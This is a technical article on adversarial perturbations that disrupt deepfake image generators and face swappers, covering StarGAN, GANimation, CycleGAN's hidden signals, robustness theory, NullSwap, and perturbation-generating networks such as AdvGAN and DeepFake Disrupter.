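| Features at layer 4 | 0.656 |
| Features at layer 7 | 0.478 |
| Features at layer 10 | 0.331 |
| Features at layer 11 | 0.817 |
| The output image | 1.365 |

Even the weakest of these attacks caused an error more than four times the threshold for success. Shifting the features inside StarGAN is enough to spoil the output image, even if the search for the perturbation doesn't use that image.

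Attacking the output still works much better than attacking an inner layer. A plausible reason is that a search at an inner layer counts any change in the features there, including changes that later layers shrink or discard. When the protector attacks the output, the gradient passes back through every layer, so the search favours changes that survive to the end. The errors also fall from layer 4 to layer 10, which we wouldn't expect if they simply grew from layer to layer.

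### GANimation's mask

GANimation amplified perturbations far less than StarGAN did, and its design offers a possible explanation. Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues (2018), in *GANimation*, have the network produce a colour image C and an attention mask A, and combine them with the photograph x:

$$\text{output} = (1-A)\cdot C + A\cdot x$$

A has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. Where A is 1, the output copies the photograph, and where A is 0, the output comes entirely from C. The network can leave hair, glasses and background unchanged and redraw only the parts of the face that move.

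At a pixel where A is 0.9, a perturbation that changes C by 1.0 moves the output by only 0.1, and the copied photograph adds at most 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. To do serious damage there, the perturbation has to both reduce A and distort C.

The mask would also explain why nullifying worked so well on GANimation, since a perturbation only needs to push A towards 1 for the generator to return the original picture. Pumarola and colleagues found that the mask easily drifts to 1 during training, and they added a penalty to prevent this.

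This is one interpretation, and there are others. GANimation makes small edits, which may leave less to disrupt. The mask may also make weaknesses harder for PGD to find without removing them, because the gradient through C is scaled by 1−A and the copied photograph's contribution can outweigh it. Longer PGD searches did disrupt GANimation much more often. Holding A at its clean value and attacking C alone could distinguish between these explanations.

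### Signals that people cannot see

None of this explains why training makes a generator so sensitive. For CycleGAN, there is good evidence that the training objective is partly responsible.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. CycleGAN learns two generators together. F turns a photograph into a map, and G turns a map into a photograph. The training loss penalizes any difference between a photograph x and G(F(x)), the photograph that G reconstructs from the map F(x).

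The round trip returned nearly identical photographs, even though a map normally contains too little detail to reconstruct one. In one example, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that looked solid grey in the map. When Chu and colleagues boosted the map's contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in the areas that had looked empty. F had encoded the missing details in this variation, and G had used it to reconstruct the photograph.

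Adding random noise to the maps with a standard deviation of 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect, so most of the hidden information must lie in fine detail. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction.

Random noise probably works here because it scrambles a message that the network had placed in the map. A protector's photograph contains no such message, so this result is consistent with the finding that noise barely disturbs an edit.

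In another experiment, closer to what the protector does, Chu and colleagues started from almost any map and used gradient descent to find a faint change that made G output an aerial photograph of their choice. The altered map looked the same as the original. The change needed for a convincing result got smaller as training went on.

Chu and colleagues argue that this happens because the round-trip penalty acts as an adversarial attack. Training F to reduce ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ amounts to searching for an input that makes G produce a particular picture. G trains at the same time, and the penalty falls fastest if G's output becomes easier to control with small input changes. They contrast this with variational autoencoders, where earlier studies needed noticeable input changes for the same kind of attack.

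StarGAN's reconstruction loss has the same structure, and a single network does both the editing and the reconstruction. During training, that network had to restore the original hair colour from its own edits, although a convincing blonde portrait doesn't show what the colour used to be. *StegoGAN* (2024), which builds on Chu and colleagues' discovery, links the hiding to cases like this, where something in one set of images has no counterpart in the other. StarGAN may well have learned to respond strongly to faint patterns, and a protector can add faint patterns of her own. This is a guess, however, because Chu and colleagues did not test face editors.

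Round trips can't be the whole cause. pix2pixHD learns from matched pairs of images and makes no round trip, yet it amplified perturbations nearly as much as StarGAN did. GANimation does make the round trip and was the hardest of the four models to disrupt. Perhaps its generator needs to hide less information in the output because its mask copies so much of the original photograph there directly.

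### Does realism require instability?

A theorem gives a more general reason to expect generators to be sensitive. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) considers programs that recover an image X from a damaged version Y, such as a blurred or shrunken copy. It assumes that the program f is deterministic, as StarGAN is, and that the damage is not invertible, meaning that some damaged images could have come from more than one original.

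Their measure of quality compares pairs of images. One collection consists of real originals with their damaged versions, (X, Y), and the other of restored images with the same damaged versions, (f(Y), Y). W is the Wasserstein distance between the two collections: roughly, how far one would have to move the pairs in one to turn it into the other. A small W means that the restored images are realistic and also fit their inputs. The theorem is

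$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant. For all programs with W below some chosen ceiling, the same positive constants m₁ and m₂ apply, and they do not depend on the network's design or training. As W approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant has to grow without limit.

An example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a blurred face y could equally well come from a smiling person or a serious one, and y occurs with both in the real collection. A deterministic program can produce only one output for y itself. For its pairs to closely resemble the real ones, it must therefore produce a smiling face for some input very near y and a serious face for another.

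In the proof, two groups of possible originals lie at least β apart. When W is small, there must then be two inputs at most a multiple of √W apart whose outputs are almost β apart. Dividing the output distance by the input distance gives the bound.

A program can stay stable by returning an average of the possible faces, but the average is blurry and W stays large. Realism alone does not force a program to be unstable either, because its outputs can be realistic without matching the pairs. Ohayon and colleagues illustrate the theorem with single numbers, where X and the noise N are both standard normal and Y = X + N. If a program divides Y by √2, its outputs have exactly the same distribution as X, and its Lipschitz constant is only 0.71. But plotted against Y, its outputs all lie on a line, while the true originals are scattered around any such line.

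The experiments support the tradeoff, with some qualifications. Ohayon and colleagues attacked more than a dozen networks that enlarge pictures fourfold, changing each input pixel value by at most one level. The networks with better joint quality tended to amplify the change more. The main plots leave out networks that were too far from the trend, but the appendix includes them.

A comparison of two face restorers, GFPGAN and RRDB, is more informative because Ohayon and colleagues trained RRDB to match GFPGAN's data and training set-up. GFPGAN produces sharp, realistic faces, while their RRDB produces blurry ones. They perturbed 1,000 small, noisy portraits to make a classifier label the restored faces female. The share labelled female rose from 63.3 to 72.2 per cent with GFPGAN but fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent with RRDB, so the attack failed on RRDB.

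This may carry over to an editor such as StarGAN, because the mathematics covers any task in which one input can have several correct outputs. Ohayon and colleagues count image-to-image translation among such tasks, but they tested only restoration and left translation for future work.

The theorem applies to a hair editor only to the extent that its results reproduce the full variety of plausible blonde portraits. An editor that gives everyone the same shade of blond can be both realistic and stable. StarGAN's discriminator scores the edited picture without seeing the original, so training does not directly enforce matching pairs. Ohayon and colleagues found, however, that restorers trained this way still came fairly close to matching them.

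The theorem is also less useful for protecting a portrait than it may appear. It guarantees that a sensitive pair of inputs exists somewhere, but not necessarily near the portrait. It also predicts jumps between plausible pictures. The perturbed GFPGAN faces acquired makeup and jewellery but still looked like photographs of people, whereas StarGAN's disrupted edits are visibly broken. A jump to another plausible picture might help someone who wants her likeness to disappear from a face swap, but it is little use if she wants the tampering to show.

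### Which generators should be stable?

If these explanations are right, generators that return an average should be hard to disrupt, and RRDB was. Generators that get their variety from random numbers should also be steadier, because the theorem does not apply to them. The random numbers can determine whether the face is smiling or serious, so the choice doesn't have to depend on tiny changes in the photograph.

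In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) report measurements that can test this. They perturbed 3,000 damaged portraits by a root mean square of up to 0.01, about 2.5 levels, and divided the size of the output change by the size of the input change. They kept any random numbers the same for the perturbed and unperturbed runs. Several of the restorers they tested are flow models, in which a network gives a direction and the program moves an image along it, step by step, until the image looks clean.

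| Face restorer | How it uses the damaged portrait | Average amplification | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIR | Moves a latent code derived from it | 12.82 | 36.00 |
| OSDFace | Refines it with one diffusion step | 4.99 | 8.13 |
| GFPGAN | Restores it directly | 3.01 | 7.53 |
| CodeFormer | Restores it directly | 2.44 | 7.17 |
| RestoreFormer++ | Restores it directly | 1.77 | 6.79 |
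| DiffBIR | Starts from noise, guided by the portrait | 0.90 | 10.28 |
| FlowIE | Starts from noise, guided by the portrait | 0.64 | 3.51 |
| Flow-from-Y | Adds noise to it and moves the result | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| PMRF | Moves an averaged first estimate | 0.47 | 2.91 |
| BayesFlow | Starts from noise, guided by the portrait | 0.23 | 0.95 |

As expected, the three models that start from noise shrink the perturbation on average, the three that restore the portrait directly enlarge it, and PMRF, which begins with an average, is among the steadiest. DiffBIR's largest value shows that particular portraits can still be exposed even when the average is low.

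ELIR also adds random noise, yet it is by far the least stable of the ten models. This may be because it operates on a latent code, where small shifts can have large effects, but a single model is weak evidence for that explanation.

Flow models also show how instability builds up. For the Flow-from-Y design, Hotegni and colleagues prove that if the direction of movement has Lipschitz constant ρ at every moment, the whole process amplifies a perturbation by at most e^ρ, or about 20 times when ρ = 3. But a flow with the same ρ can instead pull neighbouring images together and shrink every perturbation by that factor, so a high Lipschitz constant in the parts of a generator allows fragility but doesn't prove it.

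The low figures in the table may be too low. Hotegni and colleagues used an attack that only queries the restorer, with 20 rounds of two queries each. A portrait of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so the attack explored a tiny fraction of the possible directions. Going by the toy calculation, a search with access to the gradient could do much better.

Small gradients can also make a generator seem robust when only the attack's search method has failed. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) describes decoders whose layers shrink the gradient so much that an ordinary attack stalls. The paper addresses this by searching for input changes that alter the latent code as well as the output.

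Some image-to-image networks appear to be fairly stable by nature. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) measured networks that remove haze from photographs and found that they amplify small changes, but that their Lipschitz constant was nearly ten times lower than an object detector's. Removing haze allows far fewer possible outputs than adding blonde hair does, so one would expect these networks to be fairly stable.

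Developers can also make a network more stable with spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value so that no matrix can enlarge a change. *From Autoencoders to CycleGAN* (2025) applies it to the discriminator of a face editor and optionally to the generator, but warns that it can slightly reduce the generator's capacity. A generator normalised this way should be harder to disrupt, though probably not immune. A block that adds its result to its own input can still double a change, and six such blocks in a row could multiply it by 64.

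Hotegni and colleagues also penalised sensitivity during training. On Flow-from-Y, this reduced the largest amplification from 1.74 to 1.16. Accuracy fell by only 0.31 decibels, and FID, a standard measure of unrealistic output, rose from 37.05 to 40.77. On BayesFlow, the largest amplification fell from 0.95 to 0.56, but FID rose from 40.24 to 57.04 and the average amplification rose slightly. At least for some designs, a manipulator could make a generator much less sensitive with little loss of quality.

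## How this differs from fooling a classifier

A protector who attacks an image generator uses the same gradients, budgets and algorithms as someone who attacks a classifier. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of adversarial attacks on computer vision, cover both cases with one formula:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} D\big(F(x),\, F(x+\delta)\big)$$

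F is any trained network, δ is the perturbation, and D measures how far the network's output moves. For a generator, D is a distance between two images.

The formula doesn't specify when an attack has succeeded. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues measure the share of altered images that receive a wrong label. Older definitions are also based on this kind of success. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness as resistance to misclassification, but a face editor assigns no labels, so it can't misclassify anything.

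### No boundary to cross

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. An attack succeeds as soon as it pushes an image over a border. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked at what happens when there is no border. Using handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, they tried to make autoencoders rebuild a completely different image from the one they received:

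$$\min_{d}\; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\lVert d \rVert$$

Here d is the change to the input, z_a is the latent code of the altered image, z_t is the latent code of the target image, and Δ is a distance between codes. C sets the penalty for altering the image. With a classifier, one can search for the largest C at which the label still flips. An autoencoder has no such threshold, so the paper tests 100 values of C on each of 25 pairs of images and plots the results.

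The plots were nearly straight lines until the altered image's code matched the target's, then levelled off. Up to that point, moving closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Changes of the size that fools a classifier barely affected the rebuilt images.

When Tabacof and colleagues applied the same procedure to classifiers, the probability of the wrong label jumped suddenly, but its logit, the logarithm of the odds, followed the same straight line as before. Most of the apparent suddenness comes from converting the logit into a probability. If an attack raises the logit of a wrong label in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the probability goes from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and 98.

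A protector therefore gets some damage with any perturbation budget, and researchers have to decide how much damage counts. Ruiz and colleagues set a success threshold, which acts like a classifier's decision boundary. This is why the success rate against GANimation jumped when the damage grew only moderately.

Damage proportional to the size of the perturbation can still be large if a generator amplifies changes as strongly as StarGAN does. Ruining the picture is also a much less demanding goal than replacing it with a specific one.

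### Kos, Fischer and Song's three attacks

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) addressed the same problem at about the same time. It describes a scenario in which two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of pictures. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so that the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request for money.

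"Adversarial Examples for Generative Models" tested three ways to alter a picture so that a generative model reconstructs it as a chosen target, mainly against a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder whose training also uses a discriminator. The classifier attack froze the generative model, trained a small classifier on its latent codes, and searched for an input that this classifier would mislabel. The VAE-loss attack adapted the autoencoder's training loss to compare the output with the target's reconstruction. The latent attack searched for an input whose latent code was close to the target's, without using the decoder.

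| Attack | What the search changes | Time for 1,000 digits | Convincing zeros from 100 house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The label assigned to the latent code | 277 seconds | No effective setting found |
| VAE loss | The output image | 734 seconds | About 5 |
| Latent | The latent code | 236 seconds | About 85 |

The VAE-loss attack is slow because every step runs the decoder as well as the encoder.

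Kos and colleagues' most useful result for protectors is that fooling a classifier attached to a generative model doesn't guarantee the corresponding picture. In their classifier attack on handwritten digits, the classifier mislabelled every image as the digit the attacker had chosen, but many of the rebuilt digits did not look like that digit. They concluded that the classifier was easier to fool than the generative model. They noticed that the classifier sometimes gave confident labels to codes unlike those of any training image, from which the decoder could not build a plausible picture.

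This also made successes hard to count. The eventual method was to feed each rebuilt image through the encoder again and classify the result, which filtered out many attacks that had fooled only the classifier.

On small portraits of celebrities, both the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack made the model rebuild another person's face, and the VAE-loss attack did it better. The attacks changed the portraits by a root mean square of 0.088 and 0.081. On either of the usual pixel scales, that is at least 10 levels out of 255, compared with Ruiz and colleagues' cap of about 6.

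Whether it works better to attack the code or the output depends on the case. Tabacof and colleagues only blurred the image when they attacked the output directly, while Ruiz and colleagues found that attacking StarGAN's output worked better than attacking any of its inner layers. Part of the reason may be that Ruiz and colleagues were pushing the output away from the normal edit, which is easier than reaching a target.

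Kos and colleagues tried pushing the latent code away from its normal value, but this usually failed. Their search penalised large changes to the image without forbidding them, so it could keep improving its objective by moving the code further away. PGD prevents this by setting a fixed limit on how much the image can change.

### No single correct output

A photograph of a cat has a correct label, so an attacker can measure how wrong the classifier is. An edit that makes a woman's hair blonde has no single correct result, so the protector usually compares the edit of the protected portrait with the same edit of the clean one. This measures only how much the result changed, and the changed picture might suit the manipulator equally well.

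Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of failure in their benchmark of protective methods: the edit goes wrong, the person's identity is lost, or the picture has visible defects. To measure identity, they use a face recogniser to compute a distance L_ID between two faces, and then calculate

$$\text{CIDR} = 1 - \frac{L_{ID}\big(x,\, G(x)\big)}{L_{ID}\big(x,\, G(x_{adv})\big)}$$

where x is the original portrait and x_adv the protected one. The ratio is needed because a generator shifts a person's identity somewhat even without a perturbation. A CIDR of 0 means that protection took the output no further from her, and 0.5 means it doubled the distance.

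The same methods can rank in opposite orders on pixel error and identity. Against the face swapper SimSwap, PGD produced a mean squared error of 0.0440 and a CIDR of 0.44, while the latent attack of Kos and colleagues produced an error of 0.0123 and a CIDR of 0.61. The latent attack also had the highest CIDR of the seven methods on four of the five face swappers.

On DiffAE, a diffusion-based attribute editor, the latent attack had a CIDR of only 0.01, although it scored highest of the seven on LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. Baek and colleagues found that the attack mainly damaged the background and left the face recognisable.

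*ID-Guard* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of outcome can itself hurt someone. It shows a disrupted fake of the actor Jackie Chan that is visibly distorted but still recognisable as him. If someone circulates it, he appears in public with a deformed face. A skilled manipulator might also repair light damage with software that fills in missing parts of faces. *ID-Guard* therefore concentrates the damage on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, and also makes the output less similar to the normal edit, as measured by a face recogniser.

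Whether a human viewer or a face recogniser should judge the fakes depends on the harm the woman pictured fears. A human viewer decides whether a fake looks believable and whether it looks like her. A recogniser can score thousands of pictures with little compute, but it is also a network that small perturbations can fool.

### An unknown second input, and only one attempt

An ordinary image classifier takes only the image. A face editor also takes an instruction, which the protector has to guess. She can at least cycle through StarGAN's short list of attributes. A face swapper is harder to cover:

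$$G(x_s,\, x_t)$$

The source x_s supplies the identity, and the target x_t supplies the pose, expression and scene. If her portrait is the source, the target can be any picture of anyone. She can test her perturbation on a sample of targets, but not on every possible one.

Someone attacking an online classifier can often submit an image, read the label, adjust the image and try again. Someone protecting an image publishes it once and normally never sees what the manipulator's software produced. This difference comes from using the attack for protection, so it applies equally to a cloak against face recognition.

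Whether an attacker can retry affects which perturbation she should choose. Baek and colleagues found that PGD caused the most disruption under ideal conditions but lost much of its effect when they compressed or blurred the images. DF-RAP, which accounts for such processing when building the perturbation, caused less disruption at first but kept more of its effect. An attacker who can retry might sensibly start with PGD, but DF-RAP may be the better choice if she has only one attempt.

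### Do the explanations of classifier failure carry over?

The explanation that many small, aligned changes add up to a large one seems to carry over well from classifiers. It doesn't depend on a class label or a decision boundary, and Tabacof and colleagues found that both kinds of network responded roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

Another well-known explanation is harder to transfer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on faint patterns that really do predict the label. They treat a feature f as a function that gives each image a number, with an average of zero. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

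$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some positive ρ, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some positive γ, so that it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Training for accuracy gives a classifier no reason to avoid it.

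In their main experiment, they perturbed each training picture until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the new classifier got 63.3 per cent right when the wrong labels were chosen at random. Training on the normal data gave 95.3 per cent accuracy, and guessing would give 10 per cent.

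The new labels might still have correlated with some ordinary visible features. To rule this out, a second version of the experiment gave every class one fixed wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7 per cent right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in clean pictures and predict their labels.

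This would also explain why attacks transfer from one classifier to another, because separately trained classifiers would find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one network's weights without using predictive features. Non-robust features may also be less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

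For a face editor, the equivalent would be a faint pattern that helps it make the right edit, perhaps a fine texture that helps it tell hair from background. A perturbation that reversed the pattern would make the editor colour the wrong area, and would probably work on other editors that had learned the same cue. In a matching experiment, researchers could perturb each photograph until an editor produced another photograph's edit, train a new editor on these mismatched pairs, and test it on clean portraits. Ilyas and colleagues worked only with classifiers.

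The theory concerns patterns already present in natural photographs. The hidden signals that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's maps look similar because they were faint and the second generator relied on them, but CycleGAN had added them itself.

The closest evidence goes against a simple transfer of the theory. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network, including a diffusion model, on datasets that contained only the non-robust features of a classifier. They then measured how well a simple classifier could name the objects from each network's internal features. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small images, ordinary classifier training achieved 64.5 per cent of the accuracy it reached with natural images, while the diffusion model achieved 14.1 per cent. With robust features only, the figures were 88.0 and 86.1 per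 cent.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways. They judged the diffusion model by classification, so their test gives little direct evidence of how a perturbation affects an edit. But their results make it doubtful that a perturbation built on a recogniser would disrupt a generator without one.

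### A borderline case: NullSwap

Many face swappers do have one inside. In simplified form, they work like this:

$$G(x_s, x_t) = R\big(E(x_s),\, x_t\big)$$

E is an identity encoder, usually a face recogniser, that turns the source portrait into a list of numbers called an embedding. R, the rest of the swapper, redraws the target face to match the embedding.

In *NullSwap*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) protect the source portrait by disturbing E. They point out that many earlier methods protected the target picture, although the scandal harms the person whose face is put into a compromising scene. Disturbing E also works without knowing the target, because E(x_s) is the same whatever x_t the manipulator picks.

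They trained a network that takes a portrait and returns a slightly altered copy. For each portrait, the training program computes the similarity between the original embedding e and the altered embedding e′,

$$\frac{e \cdot e'}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert e' \rVert}$$

and adjusts the network to reduce it. The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Other parts of the loss penalise visible changes, so there is no fixed cap per pixel. The average quality score corresponds to a root mean square change of about 2 levels out of 255.

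Wang and colleagues trained against two recognisers, ArcFace and FaceNet, and no face swapper. Using both mattered because when they trained against FaceNet alone, ArcFace still identified 84.3 per cent of the faces. The program gives a recogniser more weight when its similarity score is falling slowly and less when the score is fluctuating.

| Recogniser | Used in training | Correct name, clean portrait | Correct name, protected portrait |
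|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Yes | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| FaceNet | Yes | 91.8% | 59.0% |
| VGGFace | No | 85.3% | 52.9% |
| SFace | No | 79.1% | 51.3% |

They then ran the protected portraits through five face swappers and used ArcFace to compare each result with the swap from the clean portrait. The average similarity was 0.334, and no swapper exceeded 0.4. With CMUA, a method designed to distort the output of several generators, the average was 0.886, so those swaps had hardly changed. VGGFace, which was not used in training, gave almost the same averages.

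Recognisers could still name most of the protected portraits, which looks hard to reconcile with the other set of results. Probably the embedding moved a long way but often stayed closer to the right person than to anyone else in the collection. The similarity score also compares two fakes with each other rather than a fake with the real woman. For two of the four swappers that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the fakes differed in details of the nose, mouth and cheeks, so a friend might still recognise her.

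NullSwap attacks a recogniser, E, but the harm it tries to prevent is a generated picture. The attack can succeed even if R works perfectly, because R can draw a convincing face from the wrong embedding. A swapper that follows the embedding more faithfully should be easier to mislead. Making R steadier would therefore not help the manipulator much. The manipulator would have to harden E, for instance by adversarial training, or replace it.

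This also makes Wang and colleagues' term "black-box" a little generous. They did not need the swapper, but they trained against a recogniser of the kind that swappers contain. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, NullSwap is a grey-box attack whenever the swapper uses ArcFace or FaceNet.

The advantage may be especially large for diffusion-based swappers. When Baek and colleagues attacked DiffAE with PGD, increasing the denoising steps from 10 to 200 reduced the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.019. They think that repeated denoising gradually removes the effect of pixel-level perturbations, while a disturbed description of the source face still guides every step.

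An attribute editor differs because its output is still largely her own photograph. In a reproduction of NullSwap by Baek and colleagues, DiffAE's edits changed by a mean squared error of 0.0053, yet CIDR was 0.50. They count this as successful identity disruption, but the perturbation may equally have survived the edit and fooled the recogniser used to measure disruption, in which case the manipulator has a good fake of her.

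## How a network is trained to produce the perturbation

PGD treats every photograph as a new problem. A photographer with a thousand portraits has to run a thousand searches, each with many passes through the target generator, and nothing from one search speeds up the next. A perturbation generator replaces all of these searches with one network P, which takes any portrait x and returns a perturbation P(x). The protector now looks for a function instead of a single perturbation:

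$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(G(x+P(x)),\, r\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert P(x) \rVert \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every } x$$

E is an average over a set of training portraits, and r is again the reference image, usually the normal edit G(x).

Each training step begins just as a PGD step does. The program adds the perturbation to a portrait, runs the target generator, computes the loss and traces the gradient back to the pixels. PGD would then adjust the pixels. Training carries the gradient one stage further, to P's parameters θ:

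$$\nabla_{\theta} L = \Big(\frac{\partial P(x)}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\eta} L$$

The last factor is the gradient that PGD uses. The other factor contains the rate at which each of the perturbation's pixel values changes with each parameter. The program adjusts θ a little and moves on to other portraits. After training, perturbing a new portrait takes only one run of P, with no gradient and no target generator.

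### Three losses against a classifier

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built an influential early version, AdvGAN, to fool classifiers. It has three networks. P produces the perturbation, the target classifier f labels the perturbed image, and a discriminator D tries to tell perturbed images from untouched ones. P and D learn, while f's parameters stay fixed. The loss is

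$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f\big(x+P(x),\,t\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\, \lVert P(x)\rVert_2 - c\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+P(x))\big)$$

Here t is the wrong label the attacker has chosen, and ℓ_f is the loss used to train the classifier, so the first term is small when f outputs t. The GAN term is the adversarial loss from the original GAN, with perturbed photographs in place of generated ones. The hinge term is zero when the perturbation's overall size is at most c, and grows as the size exceeds c. α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

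To see what each part contributes, Xiao and colleagues trained reduced versions on handwritten digits, all with the same cap per pixel.

| Loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Wrong label, plus a penalty on the perturbation's whole size | 86.2% |
| Wrong label, plus the hinge penalty | 91.1% |
| Wrong label, hinge penalty and discriminator | 98.3% |

The hinge improved the attack because it lets P use perturbations up to the size limit without penalty, whereas a penalty on the whole size works against the attack even when the perturbation is far below the limit. It is more surprising that the discriminator helped, because it is meant to improve realism, and adding another objective would normally make the attack less successful. Perhaps it steers P away from crude patterns that work on only some images.

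The perturbed images looked realistic. In a test with photographs, people chose the perturbed version as the more realistic of a pair in 49.4 per cent of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing.

Excluding its training time, AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to perturb 1,000 images. FGSM took 0.06 seconds because it has to compute a gradient through the classifier, and a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours.

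Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target classifier f only during training. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) uses the classifier's internal features as the network's input instead of the picture, so the attacker needs part of the classifier for every new image. This change raised the attack's success rate against ResNet-32, a classifier of the small CIFAR-10 images, from 94.7 to 97.2 per cent.

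### Copying an unknown target

An attacker who can only submit images and read the results can train a copy of the classifier. This technique is called distillation. Training minimises the mismatch between the copy's output f(x) and the unknown classifier's output b(x) over many images x. The attacker then trains P against f.

Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Static distillation trains the copy once, on ordinary images. Dynamic distillation alternates between updating P against the current copy and retraining the copy on the original images together with the newly perturbed images and b's answers to them. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the static version succeeded 10.3 per cent of the time and the dynamic version 78.5 per cent.

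A copy trained only on ordinary images may not agree with the original on perturbed ones. P then finds perturbations that exploit the copy's mistakes but have no effect on the original. The dynamic version keeps correcting the copy on the perturbed images P produces. Static distillation did much better, at 87.3 per cent, against a digit classifier with the same design as the copy, though the dynamic version still reached 94.0 per cent.

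A protector could try this on an online editing service, but she would have to send it a great many perturbed portraits. Her copy would also have to reproduce whole edited pictures, which is presumably harder than reproducing ten class probabilities. She could not use this method if the stranger runs his own software at home, because she would be unable to query it.

### From a wrong label to a spoiled edit

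Against an image generator, the distance between two edits replaces the wrong-label term. Wang uses this distance in DeepFake Disrupter and adds two terms based on a deepfake detector, since an edit that looks ruined to a person may still pass one. If Det is the detector's output, with 1 for real and 0 for fake, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-L_D\big(G(x+P(x)),\, r\big) + C_1 \max\big(0,\lVert P(x)\rVert_2 - \epsilon\big) + C_2\,\text{Det}\big(G(x+P(x))\big) + C_3\big(1-\text{Det}(x+P(x))\big)\Big]$$

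The first term is the distance L_D between the edit of the protected portrait and the reference r. It has a minus sign because training minimizes the loss and the protector wants the distance to be large. The second is the same kind of hinge as in AdvGAN. The third is large when the detector classifies the spoiled edit as a real photograph. The fourth is large when the detector classifies the protected portrait itself as a fake. Without this term, a platform that screens uploads might remove the woman's genuine picture.

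Training updates only P's parameters. The target generator and the detector are already trained and stay fixed, although the gradient passes through both. Wang's training program can pick a random instruction at each step to cover instructions the protector can't predict.

This example shows how the terms trade off for one portrait, using the invented values C₁ = 0.5, C₂ = C₃ = 1 and ε = 5.

| Quantity | Early value | Early contribution | Later value | Later contribution |
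|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the edits | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Size of the perturbation | 5.2 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Detector's score for the edit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Detector's score for the protected portrait | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Total loss | | 0.55 | | −0.05 |

The loss falls by 0.60, all of it from the change in the detector's classification of the edit, because the other three changes cancel out. The later perturbation has a lower loss even though it distorts the edit less, so a protector who cares mainly about human viewers should give the detector terms less weight.

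### Results by detector

Wang tested each detector on 100 real photographs and 100 StarGAN edits. Precision is the share of images called real that really are, and recall is the share of real photographs called real. The real photographs were the same in every test, so recall never changed for a given detector, and all of the improvement in the F1 score, which combines the two, comes from precision. One can also work out from these figures roughly how many edits the detector let through. For the instruction "black hair":

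| Detector | F1, normal edits | F1, method of Ruiz and colleagues | F1, DeepFake Disrupter | Edits passed, of 100 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 95, 88, 11 |
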